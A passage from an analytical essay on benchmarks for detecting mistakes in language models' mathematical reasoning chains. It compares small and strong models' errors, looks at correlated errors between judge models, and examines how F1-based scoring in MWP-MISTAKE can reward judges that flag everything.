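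The models chose the students' most common wrong answer more often than that. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, got 1,781 questions wrong and matched the students in 52% of those cases. The 72-billion-parameter version got 435 wrong and matched them in 59%. Small models' mistakes are therefore not especially similar to students' mistakes, but there are many more of them to choose from.

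This is modest support for using models' mistakes in place of students'. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, so a model and a student may pick the same one for different reasons. Liu and colleagues compared only the choices, not the working behind them. For a tutoring benchmark, it would be better to use real students' solutions, as Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar did.

### What injected errors do better

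Besides realistic errors, a test needs labels for them, and someone who inserts an error already knows its location and type. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* uses this to build 1,800 faulty solutions, each labeled with the number of the wrong step and one of nine error types, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

Adding such labels afterwards is hard. Sun and colleagues asked two models to sort solutions containing a single error into the same nine types. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27%. They blame vague and overlapping definitions, and both models did much better with categories adapted to the errors. A benchmark's results by error type can therefore be badly wrong if a model sorts natural errors into a fixed list of types.

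Shi and colleagues give up some realism by putting exactly one mistake in each chain. They acknowledge that real failures may involve a cascade of mistakes, but they use only one because interacting errors would make the cause unclear. With one mistake per chain, they can ask judges what kind it is. The best of twelve models named the right type 67% of the time, compared with about 90% for the better of two groups of human experts.

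Injection also lets researchers change one property of an error and hold the others fixed. In another experiment, Yee and colleagues increased the same number in the same solution by either 1 or 101. GPT-4 recovered from 73–79% of the small errors and 94–100% of the large ones, depending on the dataset. On GSM8K, Llama-3 70B recovered from 32% of the small errors and 79% of the large ones. A collection of natural errors can't provide matched pairs like these, because a mistake that is off by 101 will usually come from a different problem than one that is off by 1, and have a different cause.

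### Natural errors depend on how they were collected

Changing the prompt alone can considerably change which mistakes a small model makes. In one test, Liu and colleagues showed each model all four options and compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. In the other, they had it rate the text of each option separately. The figures above come from the first test. In the second, Qwen2.5-72B got three times as many questions wrong (1,323), and its match with the students' most common wrong answer fell from 59% to 43%.

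The sampling method also affects which mistakes appear. If a model always chooses its most likely next word, it gives one solution per problem, and any mistake in it is probably one the model makes often. If the choice is partly random, ten attempts at a problem may also include mistakes the model rarely makes, or they may repeat one common mistake ten times. MWPES-300K therefore contains far fewer than 304,865 independent mistakes.

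Which model generates the mistakes can matter as much as the model's size. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost equally large, but in MWPES-300K, irrelevant content accounts for 4.4% of the Llama model's labels and none of the Qwen model's. Misapplied counting principles account for 7.7% of the Qwen model's labels and none of the Llama model's. On both types, these two small models differ more than the 8B and 405B versions of Llama do. The clustering may explain some of this, but the differences are a good reason to use several generators from different developers, as MWP-MISTAKE does.

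## Are a small model's mistakes too easy to catch?

Many of a small model's mistakes are too easy to test a strong judge well. Judges catch a weak model's wrong solutions far more often than a strong model's, even on the same problems. A judge that is good at catching mistakes by Llama-2 and Phi-3 may therefore still miss most of the mistakes made by a model as capable as itself.

### Fifteen models judge one another

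*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language.

Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A judge read the problem and one attempt, including its final answer, then wrote an explanation and gave a verdict. As in MWP-MISTAKE, the labels come from an answer filter, but this filter is more careful. In mathematics, several other programs and two language models rechecked the answers the first program rejected.

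A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, so comparing all failures would confuse the effect of the generator with the effect of the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured detection only on problems where every generator had given at least one wrong answer. For each problem, they drew one wrong attempt per generator, repeated the draw eight times, and averaged the results.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the judge detected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Stronger models' errors were harder to detect in all three subject areas and for nearly all the judges. The acceptance rate for correct solutions rose much less. Most judges already accepted over 70% of them, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest generators. Judges seem more likely to accept a strong model's solutions, whether or not the solutions are correct.

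"Strong" here means good at solving the problems. Qwen3-32B solved more of the hard mathematics problems than Qwen2.5-72B, though it has less than half as many parameters.

The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect a little. Answers marked wrong are probably more often correct when they come from a strong generator, and a judge loses credit for accepting them. Restricting the comparison to problems that every model sometimes fails may make this worse, because a problem with a wrong reference answer will almost always be included.

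Bad labels can't explain the whole drop, though. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B catches 68% of both models' mistakes and accepts every sound chain. Three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be sound to bring the measured rate down to 17%. If 40% of them were sound, which would already make the dataset very noisy, the true detection rate would still be only about 28%.

The judge and the stronger generator also share a developer, Alibaba, while Llama comes from Meta. This could explain some of the drop, but it can't be the main cause if judges from other developers show the same decline.

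### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a problem about prime numbers. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even when both choose 2, which happens in one case out of 36, or when both choose an odd prime, which happens in 25, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

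- Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed the possible cases and noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, got 36/36, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out 13/18.
- GPT-4o wrote that both numbers must be odd, because 2 is the only even prime. It overlooked the case where both people choose 2. Everything after that follows from the mistake, and the answer is 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the solution and described its reasoning as correct throughout.

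The judge could solve this problem, since it reached 13/18 when it read Llama's attempt. When it read GPT-4o's attempt, it followed the argument and never worked out its own answer. A model that can solve a problem can therefore still miss a mistake in an attempted solution. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points.

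On this account, weak models make surface errors that a reader can see without solving the problem, while strong models make one wrong step and keep the rest of the solution consistent with it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong attempts for self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or elementary mathematics, and missing final answers. These surface errors were less common in wrong attempts from stronger models.

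That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Surface errors and detection both decline as the generator gets stronger, but so do other things, such as untidy writing. A better test would check whether, among a single generator's mistakes, judges catch those with surface errors more often than those without. GPT-4.1-mini may also miss contradictions in a fluent solution for the same reason the judges do.

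Singh and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation for their results on MWP-MISTAKE, suggesting that small models' mistakes are easier to detect than scripted ones because they spread over several steps and form a recognisable pattern. But in the prime-number problem, GPT-4o's mistake was hidden because it spread over several steps. Their breakdown for GSM8K also fits the idea of surface errors better. GPT-4o scored 0.92 to 0.96 there on chains with altered numbers or operators, which usually contain a false equation, and 0.73 on the small models' chains.

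Zhou and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first. Error detection still fell as the generators improved.

They also tried two reasoning models as judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. The decline was smaller but persisted. Both reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems, whereas the ordinary judges' detection rates showed no clear relation to difficulty. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help most when the judge can solve the problem, but two models from one family are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

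### Poor solutions to hard problems

If the quality of the chain matters more than the difficulty of the problem, a small model's failures on a hard exam could be easier to catch than its failures on school arithmetic. Singh and colleagues report this pattern in MWP-MISTAKE. Small models do so badly on the Indian entrance-exam problems in JEEBENCH that their chains are easy to recognise as flawed, they say, while the chains for the simple problems in SVAMP are better and the mistakes in them are subtler and more localised.

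GPT-4o's scores are consistent with this, at 0.99 on the JEEBENCH chains and 0.92 on the SVAMP ones. But only three of the nine judges tested on both sets did better on JEEBENCH, so the remark doesn't hold for judges in general. Some of the weaker judges may be unable to tell a poor solution from a good one when the problem is much too hard for them.

Singh and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's high score partly to its habit of rejecting too many chains, since it often rejected correct ones on JEEBENCH too. This habit doesn't lower a judge's score on the small models' chains, because all of them count as faulty. GPT-4o reached the right final answer on only 41% of these JEEBENCH items, so it must have flagged many chains for problems that it couldn't solve itself.

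Another example from Zhou and colleagues shows how this can happen. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the bags end up with the same contents? Bob's bag holds six balls after the first move, two of them the same colour, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

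Mistakes the judge made while solving the problem itself were a common cause of false alarms on hard problems. In 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer, its explanation contained such a mistake. These mistakes can also lead to a correct verdict on a faulty chain, if the judge reaches a different wrong answer and rejects the chain for disagreeing with it. A high detection rate on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that the judge found the mistakes in the chains.

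### Models judging their own mistakes

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each judge 100 of their own wrong solutions to MATH problems. The table compares the results with those for small models' wrong solutions to MATH problems. "Repair" is the share of flagged chains for which the judge then reached the right answer.

| | GPT-4o, own | GPT-4o, small models' | GPT-4, own | GPT-4, small models' |
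|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 0.758 | 0.94 | 0.914 | 0.90 |
| Right final answer | 0.265 | 0.79 | 0.471 | 0.65 |
| Repair | 0.255 | 0.84 | 0.533 | 0.70 |

According to the main text, which gives figures only for GPT-4, the models detect both kinds of mistake about equally well. This is true of GPT-4 but not of GPT-4o, whose detection score is 18 points lower on its own mistakes.

The gap may be larger than it looks. The detection figures are probably F1 scores, since 0.94 and 0.90 appear as F1 scores in the main results. When every chain is faulty, every "faulty" verdict is right, so precision is 100% and F1 equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the detection rate. If the figures are F1 scores, GPT-4o caught 61% of its own mistakes and 89% of the small models'.

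GPT-4o's own mistakes all come from problems it had failed, but it reached the right answer on 79% of the problems behind the small models' mistakes. A low repair score on its own mistakes was almost guaranteed, because GPT-4o had to solve problems it had already got wrong. Detection would also suffer if a judge works partly by comparing a reasoning chain with its own solution. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4o is unable to recognize its own errors.

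The labels probably add to the gap, because filtering by final answer is less reliable for a strong generator, and Singh and colleagues describe no human check of these chains. If the reference answer is wrong, GPT-4o gets no credit for accepting its own sound solution or for giving the right answer again.

A fairer test would keep to the problems GPT-4o failed and have it judge wrong solutions from itself, a small model, and an unrelated model of equal strength. If GPT-4o caught errors less often in its own solutions than in the unrelated model's, that would be evidence of a blind spot for its own mistakes.

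A larger study suggests the same thing but has the same weakness. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Each judge model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family, including their own, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

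Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The more similar the generator's and judge's solutions were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the judge accepted. This held both within and across model families. In two families of Qwen models, training for reasoning made the models accept more of their own wrong answers but also more useful as judges of other families.

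One likely reason is that newer models check their work before they finish. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a Qwen3 solution still contains a mistake, Qwen3 has often checked its work once and missed it, so it is less likely to catch the mistake on a second check.

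Still, a model's own wrong answers come only from problems it has failed at least once, and similar models tend to fail the same problems. Some of the apparent bias towards familiar reasoning may arise because the judges can't solve those problems.

### Shared blind spots

When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for large collections of models. On one set of four-option questions, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between models of similar size. It was also higher between accurate models, which is a problem for using one strong model to check another.

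*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement among 15 models. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Tempting wrong options probably exaggerate the agreement, and a mathematics problem with an open answer leaves more ways to be wrong.

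A simple model shows why this matters for error detection. Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and rejects any solution with a different answer. It solves a share *q* of the problems. When it fails, it lands on the generator's wrong answer with probability *a*. It then misses a mistake only when both things go wrong, so its detection rate is

1 − (1 − *q*)*a*

A strong judge reading a weak model's failures might have *q* = 90% and *a* = 30%, which gives a detection rate of 97%. The same judge reading the failures of a similar model might have *q* = 30% and *a* = 60%, which gives 58%. These inputs are illustrative, and real judges don't always solve the problem first, as the example with the primes showed. But under the formula, small models' mistakes can be easy to catch both because the judge can usually solve the problem and because, when it can't, it tends to fail differently.

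Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

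9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The reference answers in Kohli's test are the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" are probably reasonable readings that a large minority of those people chose. Mathematics problems leave less room for reasonable disagreement, so 2.2 may not apply to them.

Choosing a judge from another family sounds like the obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it barely helped. They tested 15 open models on fixed claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

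*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure it rose slightly. The formula makes this less surprising:

| Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate | Correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
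| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Halving one model's error rate helps more than switching families, even with the higher correlation that comes from staying in the same family. A less accurate judge from another family can easily make things worse.

These family comparisons used probes that read the models' internal states rather than written verdicts, and the false claims came without supporting arguments. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text. A reasoning chain gives the judge an argument, which may be more persuasive if it resembles the judge's own thinking. That could explain why Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using a judge from a different model family.

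*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also supports mixing model families. On all seven benchmarks, consensus among models from other families picked better answers from DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions than DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it checked them itself. But this comparison changes both the number of judges and whether they are judging their own solutions.

The evidence that detection depends on the generator's strength is better than the evidence that it depends on whether the generator and judge are related, because Zhou and colleagues held the problems fixed. Both factors make MWP-MISTAKE an unusually favourable test when GPT-4o judges Llama-2's failures, because Llama-2 is much weaker and comes from another developer.

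### Benchmarks with stronger generators

Newer benchmarks take their mistakes from stronger models. Pandit and colleagues compared Hard2Verify with five earlier collections of step-labelled mathematics. They rated the models that wrote the solutions as weak in four of the collections and weak to medium in the fifth, ProcessBench. Hard2Verify's solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which attempted 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad.

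Even these models made many mistakes. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct at every step. Mistakes tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after a sound start.

The table gives the Balanced F1 of five judges, as percentages.

| Judge | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 70 |
| o3 | 83 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73 | 39 |
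| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 21 |

GPT-5 did well, even though some of the solutions were its own. All five models date from 2025, so today's best judges very probably do better. Mistakes from strong generators can therefore be detected, but they separate good judges from mediocre ones much more clearly than MWP-MISTAKE's hardest small-model chains do. Both o1 and GPT-4o scored 0.99 on those chains.

An older benchmark can greatly overstate how well a judge finds errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a *process reward model* (a model trained to rate individual steps), scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The drop can't be attributed to stronger generators alone, because Hard2Verify's problems are also harder, most of them call for an open-ended answer or proof, and its annotators marked down any claim without enough justification.

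*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of this type for science and logic. Eleven open and four closed models wrote solutions to problems in nine fields, from chemistry to reasoning by analogy, and three people looked for the first error in each solution. The benchmark has 3,595 solutions. It leaves out any with a wrong answer but no mistake that the annotators could find, which removes the answer filter's main source of bad labels.

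Judges found errors less reliably in these fields than in mathematics. General language models tended to flag correct work as wrong, while process reward models tended to miss real mistakes. On Hard2Verify, by contrast, the weaker judges accepted nearly everything. A judge that is too lenient on Olympiad proofs may be too strict on a chemistry question, so results from mathematics don't reliably predict how often judges will raise false alarms in other fields.

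### How the data age, and what they are still good for

The small-model reasoning chains in MWP-MISTAKE are fixed, so their mistakes get easier to catch as judges improve. Replacing Llama-2 with a current small model would not simply make the test hard again, since small models have improved too. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, was right 93.8% of the time on a set of medium-difficulty mathematics problems, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o.

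A model like that would fail on few school problems, and the labels would be less reliable. Harder problems would raise the failure rate again, but the filter would then miss more faulty chains, and expert readers would have to do the labeling.

Older models' mistakes are still useful for comparing weaker judges. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B and found that their detection rates were closer when stronger models had made the mistakes, because both judges missed more of them. A developer choosing between two cheap judges may therefore learn more from a weak model's mistakes than from GPT-5's, which both judges might miss.

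A small model's mistakes are also the right test for a judge whose job is to check a weak model. On the same medium-difficulty problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o removed the solutions it judged wrong. The smaller model gained more because GPT-4o caught more of its mistakes. Easy-to-catch mistakes are an advantage in such a system, and a benchmark made of them tests the judge on the kind of mistakes it will have to catch.

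For a judge meant to supervise stronger models, a low detection rate on a small model's failures is more informative than a high one. If the labels are correct, a judge that misses Llama-3.1-8B's contradiction about the primes is unlikely to notice GPT-4o's missing case, but catching the contradiction is only weak evidence that it would notice the missing case.

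## What does a score on such a benchmark measure?

A high score on MWP-MISTAKE's small-model chains mainly shows that a judge often labels chains faulty. Every chain in that part of the dataset counts as faulty, so false alarms never lower the score, and a judge that rejected everything would get the top score. Adding correct chains would penalise false alarms, but a judge can still reach the right verdict without checking the reasoning, by solving the problem itself, recognising a weak model's writing, or remembering the answer.

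### The published scores

Singh and colleagues gave each judge a problem and a chain, and asked it to say whether the chain was correct, rewrite it if it wasn't, and give a final answer. They scored two parts of the dataset separately. The mixed part has the correct chains and their altered versions, and the small-model part has only the small models' failures. The table gives averages over the five problem sources.

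| Judge | Detection (F1), mixed | Detection (F1), small-model | Right answer, mixed | Right answer, small-model | Repair, mixed | Repair, small-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.94 | 82% | 69% | 83% | 73% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.73 | 0.90 | 82% | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 77% | 54% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.56 | 66% | 25% | 61% | 37% |

All of these judges are now old, so how to interpret their scores matters more than the scores themselves. Singh and colleagues conclude from the detection scores that GPT-4o and other models catch small models' mistakes more easily than scripted mistakes. They attribute this to how a small model's error spreads over several steps.

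They also compared GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, on four of the sources. On the small-model part, the two models' detection scores differed by at most 0.02 for every source. On the mixed part, o1 averaged 0.75 and GPT-4o averaged 0.82. The paper's abstract says o1 "remains weak in mistake detection".

The detection score did not reflect a large difference in mathematical ability between o1 and GPT-4o. On the small-model chains from JEEBENCH, the Indian entrance exam, both had a detection score of 0.99, but o1's final answer was right 89% of the time and GPT-4o's 41%.

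On MATHBENCH's middle-school and high-school questions, o1's final answers were right only 45% of the time on the mixed part and 38% on the small-model part. These scores are hard to believe, because a model that can handle the entrance exam shouldn't fail most of these questions. MATHBENCH questions are multiple-choice, and the prompt's instruction is to give "just the number", so o1 may have answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept, but this is a guess.

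### What the final answers and repairs measure

GPT-4o gave the right answer on 98% of the mixed GSM8K items, but it often didn't need to recover from the scripted mistake to do so. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 version that the original GSM8K and MATH solutions may contain the final answer. The rules that insert mistakes usually leave it there. All six of the altered Gerald solutions they print still contain the right answer, 5, in "50 / 10 = 5".

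GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 84% on the small-model GSM8K items. Those chains don't contain the right answer to copy, and the problems are also harder, since the small models had failed them. Either difference could explain the drop. Singh and colleagues don't report how often each judge solves the same problems without seeing a chain, which would be a useful comparison.

The repair score has a similar weakness. It counts a chain as repaired if the judge flags it and then gives the right final answer, so a judge can get full credit by ignoring the chain and solving the problem from scratch. According to the 2024 version, GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and its corrected chains averaged 308 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4. GPT-4o's repair rates are also close to its rates of right answers, as we would expect if it mostly repaired chains by solving the problems itself.

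In a second version of the task, the judge had to detect mistakes without correcting them. GPT-4o's score for final answers on the small-model GSM8K chains was then 0.61 instead of 0.84. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o struggles to correct mistakes unless told to. However, the judge in this version was prompted for the final answer "based on the provided solution". A judge that follows this instruction literally will give a wrong answer when the solution is faulty.

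### F1 with no correct chains

Precision is always 1 on the small-model part, as it was when models judged their own mistakes, so F1 is 2*R* / (1 + *R*), where *R* is the detection rate. F1 is therefore higher than *R*, except when *R* is 0 or 1. For example, a judge that misses half of the mistakes has an F1 of 0.67.

Singh and colleagues don't say how they calculated F1, but their numbers fit this formula. For GSM8K, they break each judge's results down by type of chain. The column headings call these figures F1 scores, but they behave like simple shares of right verdicts:

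| Judge | Figure in the breakdown (*R*) | 2*R* / (1 + *R*) | F1 published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Rounding in the breakdown can explain the differences of 0.01. The scores in the 2025 version are slightly higher, at 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for GPT-4, so the breakdown probably comes from the earlier run.

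GPT-4o's average of 0.94 therefore corresponds to a detection rate of about 89%. It missed roughly one small-model mistake in nine, although the score might suggest one in seventeen. A judge that always outputs "faulty" would score 1.0, higher than any model in the study.

### The always-"faulty" judge on the mixed part

The mixed part has only one correct chain for every six altered ones. With "faulty" as the positive class, a judge that labels every chain "faulty" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 6/7 and an F1 of 0.92.

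The published scores seem to use a different F1, one that rewards this judge less. It calculates F1 once with "faulty" as the positive class and once with "correct", then averages the two, weighted by the number of chains in each class. GPT-4o's results on GSM8K show how this works:

1. There are 93 correct chains. GPT-4o accepts 69% of them, or about 64, and flags 29.
2. There are 558 altered chains. GPT-4o flags about 483 and accepts 75.
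3. F1 for "faulty" is 2 × 483 / (2 × 483 + 29 + 75) = 0.90.
4. F1 for "correct" is 2 × 64 / (2 × 64 + 75 + 29) = 0.55.
5. The weighted average is (558 × 0.90 + 93 × 0.55) / 651 = 0.85, which is the published score.

The same calculation reproduces the published GSM8K scores for all twelve judges to two decimal places. An ordinary F1 on faulty chains would give GPT-4o a score of 0.90. The match is strong evidence that the published scores use the weighted version, though this is still an inference.

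The judge that always answers "faulty" scores 0.79 under the weighted formula. Tyen and colleagues used the same kind of average, and always rejecting scored 78 out of 100 on most of their puzzles.

A score of 0.79 would be a good result in MWP-MISTAKE. On GSM8K, it equals Claude 3 Opus's score and beats GPT-4's 0.72. All five sources have the same six-to-one ratio of wrong to correct solutions, so if their scores are all computed with the same formula, a judge that rejects every solution would average 0.79. Of the twelve judges, only GPT-4o has a higher average, by 0.01.

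A sensible judge can even score lower than one that rejects every chain. Suppose a judge accepts every correct chain and rejects every chain with an altered number, an altered operator or an inserted step. It also accepts chains with shuffled or deleted steps because, as Singh and colleagues concede, these contain no explicit error. This judge would score 0.76, close to o1's average of 0.75 on the mixed part. Because o1's results by type of chain aren't published, it isn't clear whether o1 behaved this way, and its score alone is poor evidence that it is weak at detecting errors.

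GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4 on the mixed GSM8K chains, 0.80 to 0.72, which Singh and colleagues suspected was a sign of memorised training data. The breakdown also offers a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 may have been more likely to accept untidy but mostly true solutions. Both models caught about 82% of the chains with altered numbers or operators. GPT-3.5's whole lead came from chains with shuffled, deleted or inserted steps, of which it flagged 71% and GPT-4 flagged 42%.

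### Were the small models' mistakes really easier?

GPT-4o's scores of 0.94 and 0.80 are not directly comparable, because catching the same share of wrong chains would produce different scores on the two parts of the benchmark. On GSM8K, GPT-4o caught 87% of the altered chains. If it had caught the same share of the small models' chains, its F1 would have been 0.93 on the small-model part and 0.85 on the mixed part. That gap would come entirely from the F1 formula and the 93 correct chains, not from any difference between the mistakes.

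GPT-4o caught only 73% of the small models' GSM8K chains. Nine judges have results for both the small models' chains and the altered chains, and seven of them caught a larger share of the altered chains, even though a third of the altered chains have no explicit error. For GSM8K, then, most judges found the small models' mistakes harder to catch, contrary to the claim that they are easier.

The claim may still hold for other sources. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 on MATHBENCH and JEEBENCH implies that it caught about 98% of the small models' chains there. But we can't tell from its scores on the mixed part, 0.80 and 0.79, how many altered chains it caught. A judge would score 0.80 if it caught 75% of the altered chains and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones, or if it caught all the altered chains and wrongly flagged 97% of the correct ones.

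### Readiness to object

GPT-4o accepted only 69% of the correct GSM8K chains, compared with 95% for GPT-4. GPT-4o therefore raised about six times as many false alarms, which the small-model score does not include.

Random objections could close about two-thirds of the F1 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If 27% of GPT-4's "correct" verdicts were changed to "faulty" at random, it would accept 69% of the correct chains, the same as GPT-4o. Its detection rate on the small models' chains would rise from 52% to 65%, and its F1 from 0.68 to 0.79, compared with GPT-4o's 0.84. GPT-4o's detection rate would still be 8 points higher, which could be real skill.

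Two common remedies combine the detection rate with the share of correct chains that the judge accepts. *Balanced accuracy*, which Zhou and colleagues use, is the average of the two. *Balanced F1*, which Zheng and colleagues use for ProcessBench, is their harmonic mean. The table gives both scores for the GSM8K results, pairing the small models' chains with the dataset's correct ones.

| Judge | Correct chains accepted | Small-model chains caught | F1 (2024) | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
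|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 94% | 76% | 0.87 | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 73% | 0.84 | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 52% | 0.68 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 52% | 0.69 | 68% | 64% |

Claude 3 Opus scores far higher than GPT-4o on both balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean, although their F1 scores are almost the same. GPT-4 leads GPT-4o by 3 points on balanced accuracy, which is too small a difference to mean much with only 93 correct chains, but it falls behind on the harmonic mean. Unlike balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean penalises GPT-4 for doing much better on one class of chains than on the other.

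Guessing also affects the two measures differently. A judge that ignores the chain and labels it faulty with some fixed probability gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever that probability is. Its harmonic mean is 50% if it labels chains faulty half the time, 18% if it does so nine times out of ten, and zero if it always does. Balanced accuracy is therefore easier to read as skill above chance, while the harmonic mean also reflects the judge's bias towards one label.

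That bias can change with how a model is run. Zheng and colleagues tested the open judges with a single answer and with the majority vote of eight answers. With the majority vote, the share of correct GSM8K chains that QwQ-32B-Preview accepted rose from 67% to 95%, while the share that Qwen2.5-7B accepted fell from 66% to 33%. A ranking that depends heavily on bias may therefore change with the settings.

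In their review of F1 and related measures, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) object that these measures stress one class, which seems inappropriate for general classification. Both classes matter in error detection, and their relative importance depends on the use. Singh and colleagues warn that a tutor built on these models could discourage pupils by marking correct work as wrong. Suppose a class hands in 80 correct solutions and 20 faulty ones, and the judges perform as they did on GSM8K. GPT-4o would catch about 15 of the faulty solutions and wrongly flag 25 correct ones. GPT-4 would catch 10 and wrongly flag 4, so many teachers would prefer it despite its lower F1 on the benchmark.

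The detection rate and the false alarm rate together are enough to make that choice, but no single number is. Readers can calculate the other measures from these two rates.

### Solving the problem instead of reading the chain

Even if MWP-MISTAKE's small-model part had as many correct chains as faulty ones, a judge could get a perfect score without checking any reasoning. It could solve each problem itself and label a chain faulty if the chain leads to a different answer. The answer filter guarantees that this works, because it keeps only chains whose answer differs from the reference.

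Leaving the final answer out of the chain does little to prevent a judge from detecting the error by comparing answers. Mixtral's attempt at the Gerald problem ends with "400 / 10 = ####", and any judge that has the correct answer, 5, can compute that 400 / 10 is 40.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to write their own solutions for comparison. In one of their examples, the question is whether it follows from four facts that platypuses are reptiles: some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The options are "yes", "no" and "uncertain", and the reference answer is "uncertain" because the facts don't rule out a mammal being a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B chose "uncertain". Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, described the reasoning as mostly correct but rejected the response because the judge's own answer was "no".

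This habit can push a judge below chance. If a judge always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct response because the answer never matches its own. It also accepts a wrong response whenever the generator picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if the choices are random. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, the average of 0% on correct responses and 50% on wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some judges scored below 50% on the hardest questions in everyday-language reasoning, some of which have three options.

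Solving ability also predicts judging ability. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between how often a model solved the problems and its balanced accuracy as a judge was above 0.9. We would expect this if judges solve the problem themselves and compare answers, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a model that understands a topic well should be better at both solving problems and reading solutions.

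MWP-MISTAKE provides some evidence that judges read the steps as well as the final answer. GPT-4 flagged 89% of the GSM8K chains with replaced numbers. If many of these chains still show the right answer, as the Gerald example does, GPT-4 can't have relied on the answer alone.

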